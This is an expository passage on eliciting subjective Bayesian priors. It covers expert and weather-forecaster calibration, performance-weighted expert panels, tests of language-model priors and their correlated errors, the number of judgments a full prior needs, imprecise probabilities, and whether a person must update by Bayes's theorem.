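Weather forecasters are the main exception. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) reports two experiments with nine forecasters at the US National Weather Service offices in Denver and Milwaukee. Whenever they were on public forecasting duty, the forecasters also gave medians for the coming high and low temperatures. Five then found 50% and 75% intervals by bisection, as the oncologist did. The other four gave probabilities for intervals 5°F and 9°F wide, centered on their medians.

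| Office | Type of interval | Stated probability | Temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Bisection | 50% | 45.5% |
| Denver | Bisection | 75% | 73.5% |
| Milwaukee | Bisection | 50% | 53.9% |
| Milwaukee | Bisection | 75% | 79.4% |
| Denver | Fixed, 5°F | 60% on average | 46% |
| Denver | Fixed, 9°F | 80% on average | 66% |
| Milwaukee | Fixed, 5°F | 47% on average | 40% |
| Milwaukee | Fixed, 9°F | 72% on average | 66% |

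Over 564 forecasts, the intervals from bisection were almost perfectly calibrated. They were also informative, at less than half the width of the intervals Murphy and Winkler built from the previous five years' temperatures. The forecasters' medians missed the actual temperature by less than 4°F on average, compared with 7°F to 9°F for the historical medians.

These results make anchoring a less convincing explanation of narrow intervals, at least for experienced judges. All nine forecasters began with a median, which should have made their intervals too narrow if anchoring were the cause, yet only those who used fixed widths had this problem, especially in Denver. The question format may explain the difference, but different people answered each format, with only two per office in the fixed-width groups, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the format from differences between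 people.

It is also unclear why forecasters do so well. They had been issuing rain probabilities for more than five years on average, and they learned the next day whether it had rained. But Murphy and Winkler found no improvement from the first half of the experiments to the second, and the forecaster who seemed to do best had the least experience, 1.5 years. Lichtenstein and colleagues left it open whether training, experience, special instructions or the subject itself explains the difference. The oncologist, by contrast, judges a new drug perhaps a few times in a career and never learns its exact response rate.

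### Validation on expert panels

The experiments leave out professionals who answer questions about their own field. Cooke's classical model provides evidence about them because every panel has to answer seed questions before the analyst can calculate the weights. Cooke's collection includes 33 professional panels held since 2006, with 320 experts.

If an expert's calibration score is above 0.05, the analyst can't reject the expert's calibration at the usual 5% level. Only 93 of the 320 experts passed this lenient test. Half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. The confident expert in the earlier example, who missed 8 of 20 answers, scored 0.006. An expert who missed 6 of 10 seed questions, half too high and half too low, would score 0.002. So the typical expert's 90% intervals probably held the true value only about half the time, or somewhat more often on panels with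 many seed questions.

More encouragingly, 25 of the 33 panels had at least one expert with an acceptable score, but these experts are hard to identify without a test. In the few studies where experts rated each other, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by citations did about as well as weighting them equally. Performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance within an expert's field either, which is a reason for caution about using laboratory results to argue for or against experts' accuracy.

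If good judges are rare but a test can find them, giving them more weight should improve the combined estimate. On the seed questions themselves, Cooke's performance weights had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 panels. Equal weights were best in 3, and averaging the experts' quantiles was best in 4. But this comparison favors performance weights, because the analyst used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate them. A fair test needs questions that had no influence on the weights. The answers to the real questions usually arrive long after the study, if ever, so researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

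Researchers have disagreed about how to test performance weights, which favor experts who did better on seed questions (questions whose answers the analyst already knows). In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, tested the weights on it, and found that they had no reliable advantage. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. If an expert badly misses one question, leaving it out improves the expert's record, so the expert gets more weight when the analyst tests the weights on that question.

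In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested the weights on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, on a score that multiplies calibration by information. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in a thousand times. The advantage came from narrower distributions. On the test questions, the performance-weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high.

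So performance weights give a sharper answer, but the evidence that they represent uncertainty more accurately is weaker. An analyst who mainly fears overconfidence has some reason to prefer equal weights. Also, a fifth of a panel's seed questions is often just a handful, which makes each test weak, and most of the validation data comes from people who use and advocate the method.

### How far experts disagree

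Calibration is how well experts' judgments match the truth. A separate problem is that two experts may give different priors for the same quantity. Readers then want to know whether the conclusion depends on which expert the analyst asked.

This matters most for Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observed data under one by its probability under the other. Suppose the doctor with 7 successes in 10 patients compares "the rate is exactly one half" with "the rate is something else", using a prior over the other values. The probability of the result is 0.117 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, it is 0.112 with the doctor's Beta(2,2) prior, 0.091 with the flat prior and 0.040 with the optimist's Beta(14,1). The Bayes factors for the second hypothesis are therefore 0.95, 0.78 and 0.34. All three are below 1, so they all favor the first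 hypothesis, but the evidence against the second is almost three times as strong with the optimist's prior as with the doctor's.

In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) elicited priors from six academic psychologists in different fields. They reanalyzed 1,710 psychological studies with each of these priors and with common default priors, then checked whether changing the prior reversed the direction of the Bayes factor, moved it to a different category of evidence, or changed its value. The values depended on the prior, but these changes did not necessarily affect the qualitative conclusion. This is mildly reassuring about tests of whether an effect exists, but the study covers only six experts from one discipline, and experts in other disciplines may disagree more.

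### Language models as experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and since about 2024 researchers have tried asking large language models instead. These AI systems are trained on enormous amounts of text, including much of the scientific literature, and in *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues treated them as a way to query that literature.

Early results looked promising. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models for a prior mean and standard deviation for each regression coefficient, which measures how strongly a variable is associated with the outcome. They combined the answers from 100 versions of the prompt. One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. On this task, the regression reached good accuracy over six months earlier in the study with the elicited priors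 than with an uninformative prior. Most of the language models they used are now several generations old.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested the calibration of eleven LLMs, most of them from 2025. They wrote 400 questions about statistics calculated from four datasets on personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The LLMs gave an estimate and a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

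Larger models did better, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning didn't consistently help, and in a small experiment, web search made the estimates worse overall. The models also tended to underestimate health percentages, with a median estimate of 18% when the true median was 40%. Hobor and colleagues call this anchoring toward low values, but it differs from the anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment because nobody had shown the models a low number.

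They then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to decide how much wider its intervals should be. The procedure was as follows:

1. Set aside 30% of the questions in a dataset, whose answers are known.
2. For each of these questions, divide the error in the model's estimate by the width of its interval.
3. Find the value that about 95% of these ratios do not exceed. With 30 questions, this is simply the largest ratio.
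4. For each new question, extend the interval by that many widths above and below the estimate.

Suppose a model estimates 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, and the value from step 3 is 3. The corrected interval extends 12 points in each direction, 3 times the original width of 4 points, so it runs from 8% to 32%. In the study the value was typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but their formula adds that many widths on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals are 4 to 10 times as wide. After the correction, most intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

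The method works only if the new questions are exchangeable with the ones set aside. Here they were, because both came from the same random selection. But analysts usually elicit priors because good data don't exist, and questions without good data may well be harder than those with known answers. Cooke's seed questions may likewise be easier than the questions an analyst needs answered.

Another way to judge a prior is by how many real observations it is worth. *OpenEstimate*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, tested priors from six 2024 and 2025 models for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, many of them too specific to have appeared in print. It compared each prior with an estimate from five randomly drawn observations. On average, the priors were about as accurate as those estimates.

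That average combines subjects with very different results. In Renda and colleagues' results for o4-mini, the prior was closer to the truth than an estimate from five observations for 74% of the health statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Against 30 observations, the figures fell to 38% and 9%. Combining the model's prior with five observations gave a better answer than combining a flat prior with them about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

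A prior should carry as much weight as the knowledge behind it is worth in observations. Overconfidence is the amount by which the weight exceeds that worth. The standard deviation the oncologist stated gave her prior the weight of 22 patients, but her knowledge was not necessarily worth that many. For the language models, the stated width was a poor guide to overconfidence, since Renda and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

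Language models also give priors for parameters that have no scientific basis. In *Distribird*, Süli, Eigner and Hollós (2026) asked models for priors on such parameters, including typographical errors and settings internal to a piece of software. A single prompt produced a confident prior in 11 of 30 cases. Their software searches the literature first and declines such requests. Its priors could be traced to particular papers, but on real parameters they were no better than those from a single prompt.

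### Why pooling similar answers creates false confidence

An analyst who doubts a language model's answer can easily ask the same question 20 times, rephrase it, or ask several companies' models. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested whether this works for regression coefficients, using Claude Opus 4.7 and, for most experiments, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The errors in different answers had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated questions, rephrased questions and, in most cases, different companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one answer.

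The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each answer has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of K answers then has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1−ρ)/K)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks to σ²/K. If ρ is 0.95, the variance stays above 0.95σ² however many answers the analyst collects. Averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by only 2.4%.

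Averaging such answers wastes effort, but treating them as independent does more harm. The analyst then believes that the standard deviation of the error is σ/√20, or 0.22σ, when it is really 0.98σ. The resulting "95%" interval contains the truth only about 35% of the time. With 100 answers, the interval is narrower but its center is hardly any closer to the truth, so it contains the truth only about 16% of the time.

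Whether this happens depends on the method of pooling. A linear pool is safe in this respect, because it is never narrower than its members are on average. The logarithmic pool in the clinicians' example was also fairly safe, because its weights added to 1. But some proposals for combining language models' priors multiply the densities with a weight of 1 each, which is correct if the errors are independent. Zou and Liu prove that if the errors share a fixed bias, the pooled center settles on the wrong value as the number of answers grows, while the width shrinks toward zero. The probability that the interval contains the truth therefore also goes to zero.

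Much of the models' shared error arose because they tended to describe how a variable relates to the outcome when other variables also change, whereas a regression coefficient describes its effect while the others stay fixed. For example, houses with more rooms sell for more, but among houses of the same size an extra room may add little to the price, or even lower it. When Zou and Liu removed this common component, the correlations between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. In practice, neither better prompts nor algebra repaired the priors.

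Human experts who have read the same papers must also share some errors, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Their errors are probably less correlated than those of models trained on much the same text.

### When a model's prior helps

Even a prior with shared errors may be better than none. To test this, Zou and Liu compared the models' priors with the strongest standard priors centered on zero, which represent no opinion about the direction of an effect. Many earlier studies used weaker comparisons. So that no model could have memorized the data, Zou and Liu assembled 1,434 New York City house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training had ended. With 20 sales to learn from, the model's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8%. The advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100.

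They then chose 18 further problems by a rule fixed in advance, again with 20 observations each. The model's prior clearly helped on six, reducing the error by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and increased the error on four, by between 8.8% and 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions had little to do with how the data arose, so the model had misleading information. The other two used real data on air quality and on voting in US counties. The gains were small compared with the worst losses, so a model's prior is a poor choice when the analyst cannot limit the damage.

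The models drew what knowledge they had from the names of the variables. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels such as "feature 1", the models gave priors centered at or near zero. In another test, they described three systems governed by known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, without giving the formulas. The model got the direction of every real effect right and assigned exactly zero to every irrelevant variable, but it got the magnitudes wrong.

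Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, tested three language models on two datasets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete. The models got the direction of every association right but often got the width of the priors wrong. Each model proposed a more confident and a more cautious set of priors for each problem. For heart disease, all three favored the confident set, but for two of them the cautious set agreed better with the data.

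### Trusting the center and the width

The center of an elicited prior can be trusted in some cases. Weather forecasters' medians were about twice as accurate as historical averages, and language models usually predict correctly whether an effect is positive or negative. The center is unreliable when the question is outside the expert's knowledge, as with the health percentages, or when the expert answers a slightly different question, as with the regression coefficients. Checks like those O'Hagan recommends, such as defining the quantity exactly, can prevent some errors of the second kind.

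The width of an elicited prior is trustworthy only if the expert has a good record on similar questions. Most people have no such record, and most experts on Cooke's panels did badly when tested. A title, a reputation or a confident manner doesn't identify the good judges.

An analyst who has no record to go on can widen the prior, using the size of the past errors as a rough guide. Another option is to set the width from the data. Zou and Liu kept the model's center and picked the width that made the observed data most probable. On a test where the model's center was deliberately useless, this cut the harm, measured against a standard prior, to about a quarter of the harm with the model's own width. On three problems where the center was good, it reduced accuracy by 0.5% to 2.5%. A third approach mixes the elicited prior with a vague one and uses the data to adjust the weight between them.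 Its error stayed within 7.5% of the best option in all 40 tests on outside problems.

These remedies work, but they change what the prior represents. A width that the analyst picks after seeing the data no longer represents what someone believed beforehand, and a conformal interval describes a model's past errors, which need not match anyone's degrees of belief. A strict subjectivist would have to get the better width from the expert, by showing her how accurate similar experts have been and asking whether she still wants a standard deviation of 0.10.

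## Why can a person's beliefs never be elicited in full?

The oncologist might widen her prior after seeing a record of other experts' errors, but that would improve only one feature of her opinion about one response rate. On the subjectivist account, she has a degree of belief about every event she can think of, and all of these beliefs must be jointly coherent. No analyst could write them all down, so every elicitation stops early and the analyst fills the gaps with assumptions.

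### The number of judgments

Suppose the analyst wants the oncologist's full opinion about n events that may or may not happen, such as the trial finishing on time, the drug damaging the liver, or a rival drug reaching the market first. Every combination of outcomes needs its own probability. There are 2^n combinations, and since their probabilities add up to 1, the oncologist has to state 2^n − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for 10 events and 1,048,575 for 20. At one judgment a minute, eight hours a day with no days off, 20 events would take her about six years.

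A person could give each of 20 events a probability and treat the events as independent, which takes only 20 numbers. But then news of liver damage in a drug trial could not change their opinion on whether the trial will finish on time. Assuming exchangeability also takes only 20 numbers, which is why analysts do it so often. That assumption suits 20 patients who take the same drug, but not events as different as a liver problem and a rival's launch. Even for patients, Gelman and Hennig doubt that exchangeability ever matches a person's beliefs exactly, since no later data can undo the commitment. They accept that Bayesians need some assumption of this kind, because otherwise they could not learn about future observations from past ones.

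A Bayesian network is a compromise in which the expert draws a diagram of which events directly influence which others, and gives probabilities only for those connections. If each of the 20 events depends directly on at most two earlier ones, 75 numbers are enough. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed methods for eliciting dependence in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* and found little guidance for analysts except on these networks. The expert gives fewer numbers because the diagram leaves out connections, and each omission is a claim that two events have no direct influence on each other. With 20 events there are more than 150 such claims, and the oncologist may accept them without believing any of them exactly.

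### Correlations

Most priors are for continuous quantities, and no finite list of numbers can describe every possible distribution for even one of those. Analysts therefore choose a family of distributions, usually the multivariate normal when there are several parameters. It requires a mean and a variance for each parameter and a correlation for each pair, so a regression with ten coefficients needs 10 means, 10 variances and 45 correlations, or 65 numbers in all.

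The correlations are easy to ignore but can matter a great deal. Suppose the oncologist gives each of ten coefficients a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst wants to predict the outcome for a patient with all ten characteristics, which depends on the sum of the coefficients. If her opinions about the coefficients are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 3.2. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it has a standard deviation of 7.4. An analyst who skips the 45 questions about correlations in effect assumes that they are all zero. This happens often because many elicitation methods, as Mikkola and colleagues point out, deal with one parameter at a time and do not elicit the joint prior.

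Moala and O'Hagan consider variances and correlations hard for experts to specify, but the experimental evidence is less discouraging. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking about the relationship between two variables. Simply asking for the correlation was the most accurate, and participants found it the least difficult. Asking for a conditional probability (if one quantity is above its median, how likely is the other to be above its median too?) came fourth for accuracy and was among the worst for coherence.

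A conditional probability also has to be very precise. If the two quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution, an answer of q implies a correlation of sin(π(q − ½)). An answer of 0.70 gives 0.59, and 0.75 gives 0.71, so rounding to the nearest five percentage points can change the correlation noticeably. Other indirect questions have the same weakness. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment by Revie, Bedford and Walls that used pairs such as male and female life expectancy in the same country. One method was to ask how much uncertainty about the first quantity would remain after learning the second. The answers often implied no correlation or a negative one, although the real correlations were all positive. This may be because even a correlation of 0.5 means that learning one quantity reduces the standard deviation of the other by only 13%, which is hard to notice.

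In Clemen and colleagues' experiments, MBA students with some statistical training judged the correlation between pairs of variables such as height and weight. People have seen many others of different heights and weights. A correlation in a prior on regression coefficients, however, describes how an expert would revise her opinion of one coefficient if she learned the value of another. Nobody has experience of that, so good results for height and weight are weak evidence that people can judge such correlations.

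The expert's answers must also be consistent with one another. If coefficient A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C cannot be below 0.28. An expert who says 0.2 has described a distribution that cannot exist. With ten coefficients, there are 120 such triples to check. Analysts can use software to move the answers to the nearest consistent set, but the expert then has to decide whether the adjusted answers still describe her beliefs.

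Predictive elicitation makes each question easier to answer. In a study of wallabies, for instance, ecologists judged how likely the animals were to be present at a site with given habitat characteristics, and the analysts inferred the coefficients from those judgments. But it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed to determine all 65 numbers.

In Clemen and Reilly's (1999) method, the expert gives a separate distribution, of any shape, for each quantity and a correlation for each pair of quantities. The analyst then joins the distributions with a copula, a function that turns separate distributions into a joint one. Clemen and Reilly use the copula that underlies the multivariate normal. Other copulas fit the same distributions and correlations but give a different probability that several quantities are extreme at once, and the expert's answers don't determine which copula to use.

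### Different priors fit the same answers

The same gap exists for a single quantity. Suppose an expert gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.674 and 0.674 for the size of an effect. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 fits these answers perfectly, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. The normal distribution puts 0.3% probability on values beyond ±3, and the Cauchy puts 14%.

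Asking for more quantiles would separate these two distributions, but others would still pass through all the new points. The additional questions would also have to be about the extremes, where people's judgments are worst. Extra answers still help rule out a bad family. When an expert judges the probabilities of several outcomes, which must add up to 1, Zapata-Vázquez, O'Hagan and Soares Bastos ask for more judgments than a Dirichlet distribution needs, so that a poor fit can show that no Dirichlet distribution matches the expert's opinion.

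Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2007 that the analyst should treat the expert's distribution as an unknown quantity and make inferences about it. Their method works as follows:

1. The analyst starts with a prior over the possible shapes of the expert's density. This is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the heights at neighboring points are strongly correlated. The curves vary around a normal density whose mean and variance are themselves unknown.
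2. The expert's answers are the data. A lower quartile of 0.28, for example, means that the area under the curve to the left of 0.28 is a quarter.
3. Bayes's theorem gives a posterior over curves. The analyst can report the average curve as the best estimate of the expert's density, with a band around it to show how much the answers leave open.

The band is wide when the person has given only three quartiles, and each further answer narrows it. Because the curves vary around a normal density, the original version gives heavy tails little probability. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, by Gosling, Oakley and O'Hagan, extends the method to cover them. Moala and O'Hagan extended it to several quantities at once, using judgments about each quantity and a few joint probabilities.

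Reporting a band of possible distributions is more honest than fitting a normal distribution and ignoring the other possible shapes. But the band still reflects the analyst's own opinions, because its width depends on the analyst's subjective prior about how smooth people's beliefs are.

### Is there an exact belief to find?

Oakley and O'Hagan's method assumes that the expert has a definite distribution and that the analyst has seen only parts of it. Lindley's comparison with an urn gives a reason to doubt this. The oncologist may be sure that she would rather bet on the next patient responding than on drawing a white ball from an urn with 20 white balls in 100. She may be equally sure that she would prefer the urn if it had 50 white balls. Her preference has to change somewhere in between, but she may have no idea whether it changes at 33 or at 37. An analyst can make her choose for every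 urn, but she might choose differently on another day. The people whose estimates shifted with the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune probably had no exact opinion before anyone asked, either.

The statistician Peter Walley built a theory on this idea in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. De Finetti's person has a single price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if an event occurs, but Walley allows two. The lower probability is the highest price the person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The oncologist might buy a ticket on the next patient's response for up to 25 cents and sell one for 45 cents or more, but do neither at prices in between. Walley still requires that no combination of bets she accepts can guarantee her a loss.

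A pair of prices like this is equivalent to a set of ordinary probabilities, and the same idea applies to whole priors. A small change in the oncologist's answer about a second patient moved the weight of her opinion between 12 and 64 imaginary patients. If she can't tell such answers apart, her belief is better described by the set of all beta priors with a mean of 0.35 and a weight between 12 and 64. After 7 responses in 10 patients, updating each prior by Bayes's theorem gives posterior means from 0.40 to 0.51. Analysts do similar arithmetic in a sensitivity analysis, but they usually regard one prior as the real one, whereas Walley treats the whole set as the belief.

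A drawback of using a set of priors is that it leaves some decisions unsettled. If the hospital will run the trial only when the expected response rate is above 0.45, the oncologist's set doesn't determine what to do, because it contains priors on both sides of that threshold. Those who favor exact probabilities will rightly object that the hospital must decide anyway, but an exact prior would settle the matter only by adding precision that the oncologist's beliefs don't have.

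Sets of priors have other problems that are harder to dismiss. The ends of the range are also exact numbers, and the oncologist may be no surer of 12 and 64 than she was of 22. A set that is too wide can also make learning impossible. If it contains every beta prior, however extreme, then after any number of patients the posterior means still run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Walley solved this by fixing the weight and letting only the mean vary, but the weight is then an exact number that nobody elicited. With a weight of 2, the expected rate can be anything between 0 and 1 before the data, lies between 0.58 and 0.75 after 7 successes in 10, and lies between 0.69 and 0.71 after 70 in 100.

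Michael Goldstein, another statistician, took a different route, which is to ask only for what people can supply. In his Bayes linear approach the expert gives means, variances and covariances, and never a full distribution. An observation D then changes the expected value of an unknown quantity θ by the formula

adjusted E(θ) = E(θ) + [cov(θ, D) / var(D)] × (D − E(D))

The doctor expected a success rate of 0.5 with a variance of 0.05. If D is the proportion of successes in 10 patients, the doctor's Beta(2,2) prior implies a variance of 0.07 for D and a covariance of 0.05 between D and the rate. If D is 0.7, the adjusted expectation is 0.5 + (0.05/0.07) × 0.2, or 0.64. This equals the posterior mean from the full calculation, although the adjustment does not require a beta distribution. In other problems the two can differ, because the formula allows only linear adjustments.

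In return, the doctor gives up some conclusions, such as the probability that the rate is above one half. Goldstein's approach also needs as many numbers as the normal prior, which for ten coefficients means 10 means, 10 variances and 45 covariances, or 65 in total. But the analyst no longer pretends that the expert also believes the distribution is normal.

### Convenience

De Finetti accused frequentists, who interpret probability as long-run frequency, of "adhockeries for mathematical convenience". Gelman and Hennig make the same charge against his followers. They argue that full elicitation is rarely feasible, so mathematical and computational ease often helps to determine a supposedly subjective prior. In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2008) writes as an imaginary critic who marvels at the coincidence that the right prior always seems to be a normal, a gamma or a beta.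 These families are popular because they are conjugate to common likelihoods, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, so the analyst can update it with simple arithmetic.

In *Comment on Article by Gelman*, Kadane (2008) answered as a subjectivist that a single conjugate prior is a reasonable place to start, citing a mathematical result that mixtures of conjugate priors can represent any prior. Mixtures are also easy to update. Suppose a doctor gives equal weight to Beta(2,2) and the optimist's Beta(14,1). After 7 successes in 10 trials, each part updates as before, and the weights change in proportion to how well each part predicted the result, from 50% each to 74% and 26%. The posterior mean is 0.69.

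So convenience doesn't force anyone to use a prior with a single peak. But each beta distribution added to the mixture requires three more numbers from an expert who already found the first two hard to give, and in practice most analysts stop at one distribution. Gelman (2008), in *Rejoinder*, was forgiving about this, writing that researchers have to balance realism against convenience in choosing the likelihood as well as the prior. That is a sensible attitude to a model, but it is more awkward for a strict subjectivist, who needs the shape of the prior to be something that a person believes.

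### Could someone who knew their prior just state their posterior?

Gelman's imaginary critic made the more radical objection that if people can state their priors, and a prior is simply what a person believes, then a statistician could show them the data and ask what they believe now, without needing Bayes's theorem. In his rejoinder, Gelman himself agreed that this exposes "a serious incoherence" in the subjectivist framework.

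In *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2012) argued that anyone who could write down a subjective prior could also write down a posterior without Bayes' theorem. A reader objected in the comments that people need the theorem because they are bad at mathematics. Anyone can recognize two long numbers, the reader said, but few would trust themselves to raise one to the power of the other in their heads. Gelman replied that he meant the contrapositive. It is silly to imagine that a person could absorb a whole data set and write down a posterior, so it is similarly silly to imagine that the person could write down a prior. He made an exception for cases such as coin flips, where physical principles supply the probabilities.

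The reader's point still holds despite this reply, because working out a belief's consequences can be much harder than holding the belief. As another reader remarked, nobody assumes that proving theorems is as easy as stating axioms. A doctor may sincerely hold something close to a Beta(2,2) prior without knowing that 7 successes in 10 trials should move the expected rate to 9/14. Gelman's conclusion would not follow if updating were the only obstacle.

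His argument works better against de Finetti's own theory, where a posterior is both the result of a calculation and the person's rate for a conditional bet. A fully coherent oncologist would therefore already have, before the trial, a rate for "the next patient responds, if 7 of the first 10 do", and similar rates for every other possible result. Nobody has all of these rates, and the ones people do have can contradict their other stated opinions. The oncologist's first prior, for example, contradicted her forecast for the case of 7 responses in 10. Bayes's theorem revealed the conflict but could not determine which opinion was mistaken. She changed the prior, but she could just as coherently have changed the forecast.

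Gelman resolves this by treating Bayesian inference as an ideal as much as a description. If the calculated posterior seriously disagrees with what a person believes, the person should reconsider the model. Subjectivists can accept that advice, which is already part of the feedback stage of an ordinary elicitation. But they can't keep the idea that a complete prior exists in the expert's head before elicitation begins.

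Kadane argues that an elicited prior, like any other part of a model, doesn't have to be exact as long as it captures the main features of the expert's opinion. He adds that eliciting a prior teaches the analyst what the parameters mean, which helps in reading the posterior later. Garthwaite and colleagues, including Kadane, also defended elicitation against skeptics who think it cannot or should not be done, on the practical grounds that it brings statisticians closer to their clients and to experts in the subject.

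As a defense of the practice this is convincing. The difficulty is to know which features are the main ones, because that depends on data nobody has seen yet. Take the normal and Cauchy priors with the same quartiles, and suppose that a study then measures the effect with a standard error of 1. The posterior means are:

| Measured effect | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
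| 6 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

If the study finds an effect of 1, the prior's median and quartiles matter most, and the analyst can safely ignore its tails. If it finds 6, the tails determine whether the conclusion falls halfway between the prior and the data or depends almost entirely on the data.

De Finetti's case for subjective priors relied on the idea that people cannot be ignorant of their own beliefs. An expert can vouch for the median and quartiles she gave, but the choice between normal and Cauchy tails usually comes from the analyst or the software's default, and she may never have had an opinion about it. Defending such a prior as a personal belief therefore justifies only the part that the person actually judged.

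## Why can observations not refute a subjective prior?

Suppose that an elicitation succeeds completely, and the analyst writes down exactly what the doctor believes about a treatment. The patients' results may still differ greatly from what the doctor expected. Gelman and Hennig argue that even then, the results cannot show that the prior was false. Their argument has five steps:

1. A subjective prior reports what a person believes, so it is not a testable claim about future observations.
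2. The person has to settle on the prior before seeing the data.
3. Changing the prior afterwards, other than by Bayes's theorem, violates coherence.
4. The prior must therefore provide in advance for every conclusion that the person might later reach, including the rejection of a model.
5. So the data can only set off changes that the prior already contains. They cannot give the person a reason to reject the prior itself.

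Since Gelman and Hennig use "prior" in de Finetti's wide sense, the argument also covers the doctor's judgment that the patients are exchangeable.

Some subjectivists have embraced the idea that a prior cannot be wrong. In Error Statistics' *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes Lindley's 1976 reply to people who asked how he knew he had the right prior. He wrote that he did not know what "right" meant here because the theory "is about coherence, not about right or wrong". Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who rejected subjectivism, drew the same conclusion but thought it a serious defect. If the only possible error in a prior is a logical one, neither criticism nor evidence can correct it.

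De Finetti's theory connects priors with observations, because people can only settle bets on things they can observe. The doctor in the earlier example gave a probability of 3.8% to no successes in 10 patients. If no patient recovers, the doctor loses any bets made against this at that rate. But 3.8% was still the doctor's rate, and events with a probability of 3.8% sometimes happen.

### Must a person update by Bayes's theorem?

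The claim that any other change violates coherence needs a separate argument, because the Dutch book against the geneticist exploited prices that conflicted at a single moment. In 1973, the philosopher Paul Teller published a version that extends over time, which he credited to David Lewis.

The doctor gives the first patient a 0.5 probability of recovering, and the second a 0.6 probability if the first recovers. Suppose the doctor plans to jump to 0.8 instead when that happens. A bookmaker who knows about the plan can proceed as follows:

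1. Today, the bookmaker pays the doctor 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second patient recovers. If the first patient does not recover, the doctor returns the money and the ticket is void.
2. Also today, the bookmaker sells the doctor a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if the first patient recovers.
3. If the first patient recovers, the bookmaker sells the doctor a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the second patient recovers.

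If the first patient does not recover, the doctor has lost 10 cents. If the first patient does recover, the doctor makes 10 cents on the small ticket, has received 60 cents, and pays 80. The two $1 tickets cancel out whatever happens to the second patient, so the doctor has again lost 10 cents. If the doctor planned to move to a probability below 0.6, the bookmaker would reverse all the bets. Skyrms (1993) adds that, conversely, a person who has coherent beliefs today and updates by Bayes's theorem is safe from such strategies.

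The main doubt about this argument is whether the doctor is inconsistent. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, follows the philosopher David Christensen in comparing this kind of case to a change of mind. Someone who believes a statement today and denies it tomorrow is not inconsistent, because they never held both opinions at once. In the same way, the doctor's loss comes from combining today's prices with a price that the doctor will accept only later. The philosopher Ian Hacking noticed in 1967 that a sure loss is possible only if the person follows a rule announced in advance, so a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from a doctor who sees the first result and then reconsiders.

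Howson also describes a case in which planning to break the rule is sensible. A person is certain of something today, but has reason to fear a brain disease that will make them doubt it tomorrow. By Bayes's theorem, they should remain certain even after learning tomorrow that they doubt it. They can foresee that they won't, and a bookmaker could profit from this, but their beliefs today are reasonable.

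The theorems about sure loss also assume that any two different things a person might learn are incompatible, as Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Suppose the doctor might learn that the first patient recovered, or might learn only that at least one of the first two did. Both reports can be true at once, so the assumption fails, and some people who ignore Bayes's theorem are then safe from sure loss too.

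Howson concludes that the theorem describes an ideal reasoner, who has already worked out the right response to every possible piece of evidence. Other people may see the evidence and realize they had misjudged what it would mean. If he is right, step 3 is too strong as a claim about ordinary people. But this does not make a prior refutable, because the theory doesn't specify when data are strange enough to require a new one. A person who keeps the old prior has made no mistake either.

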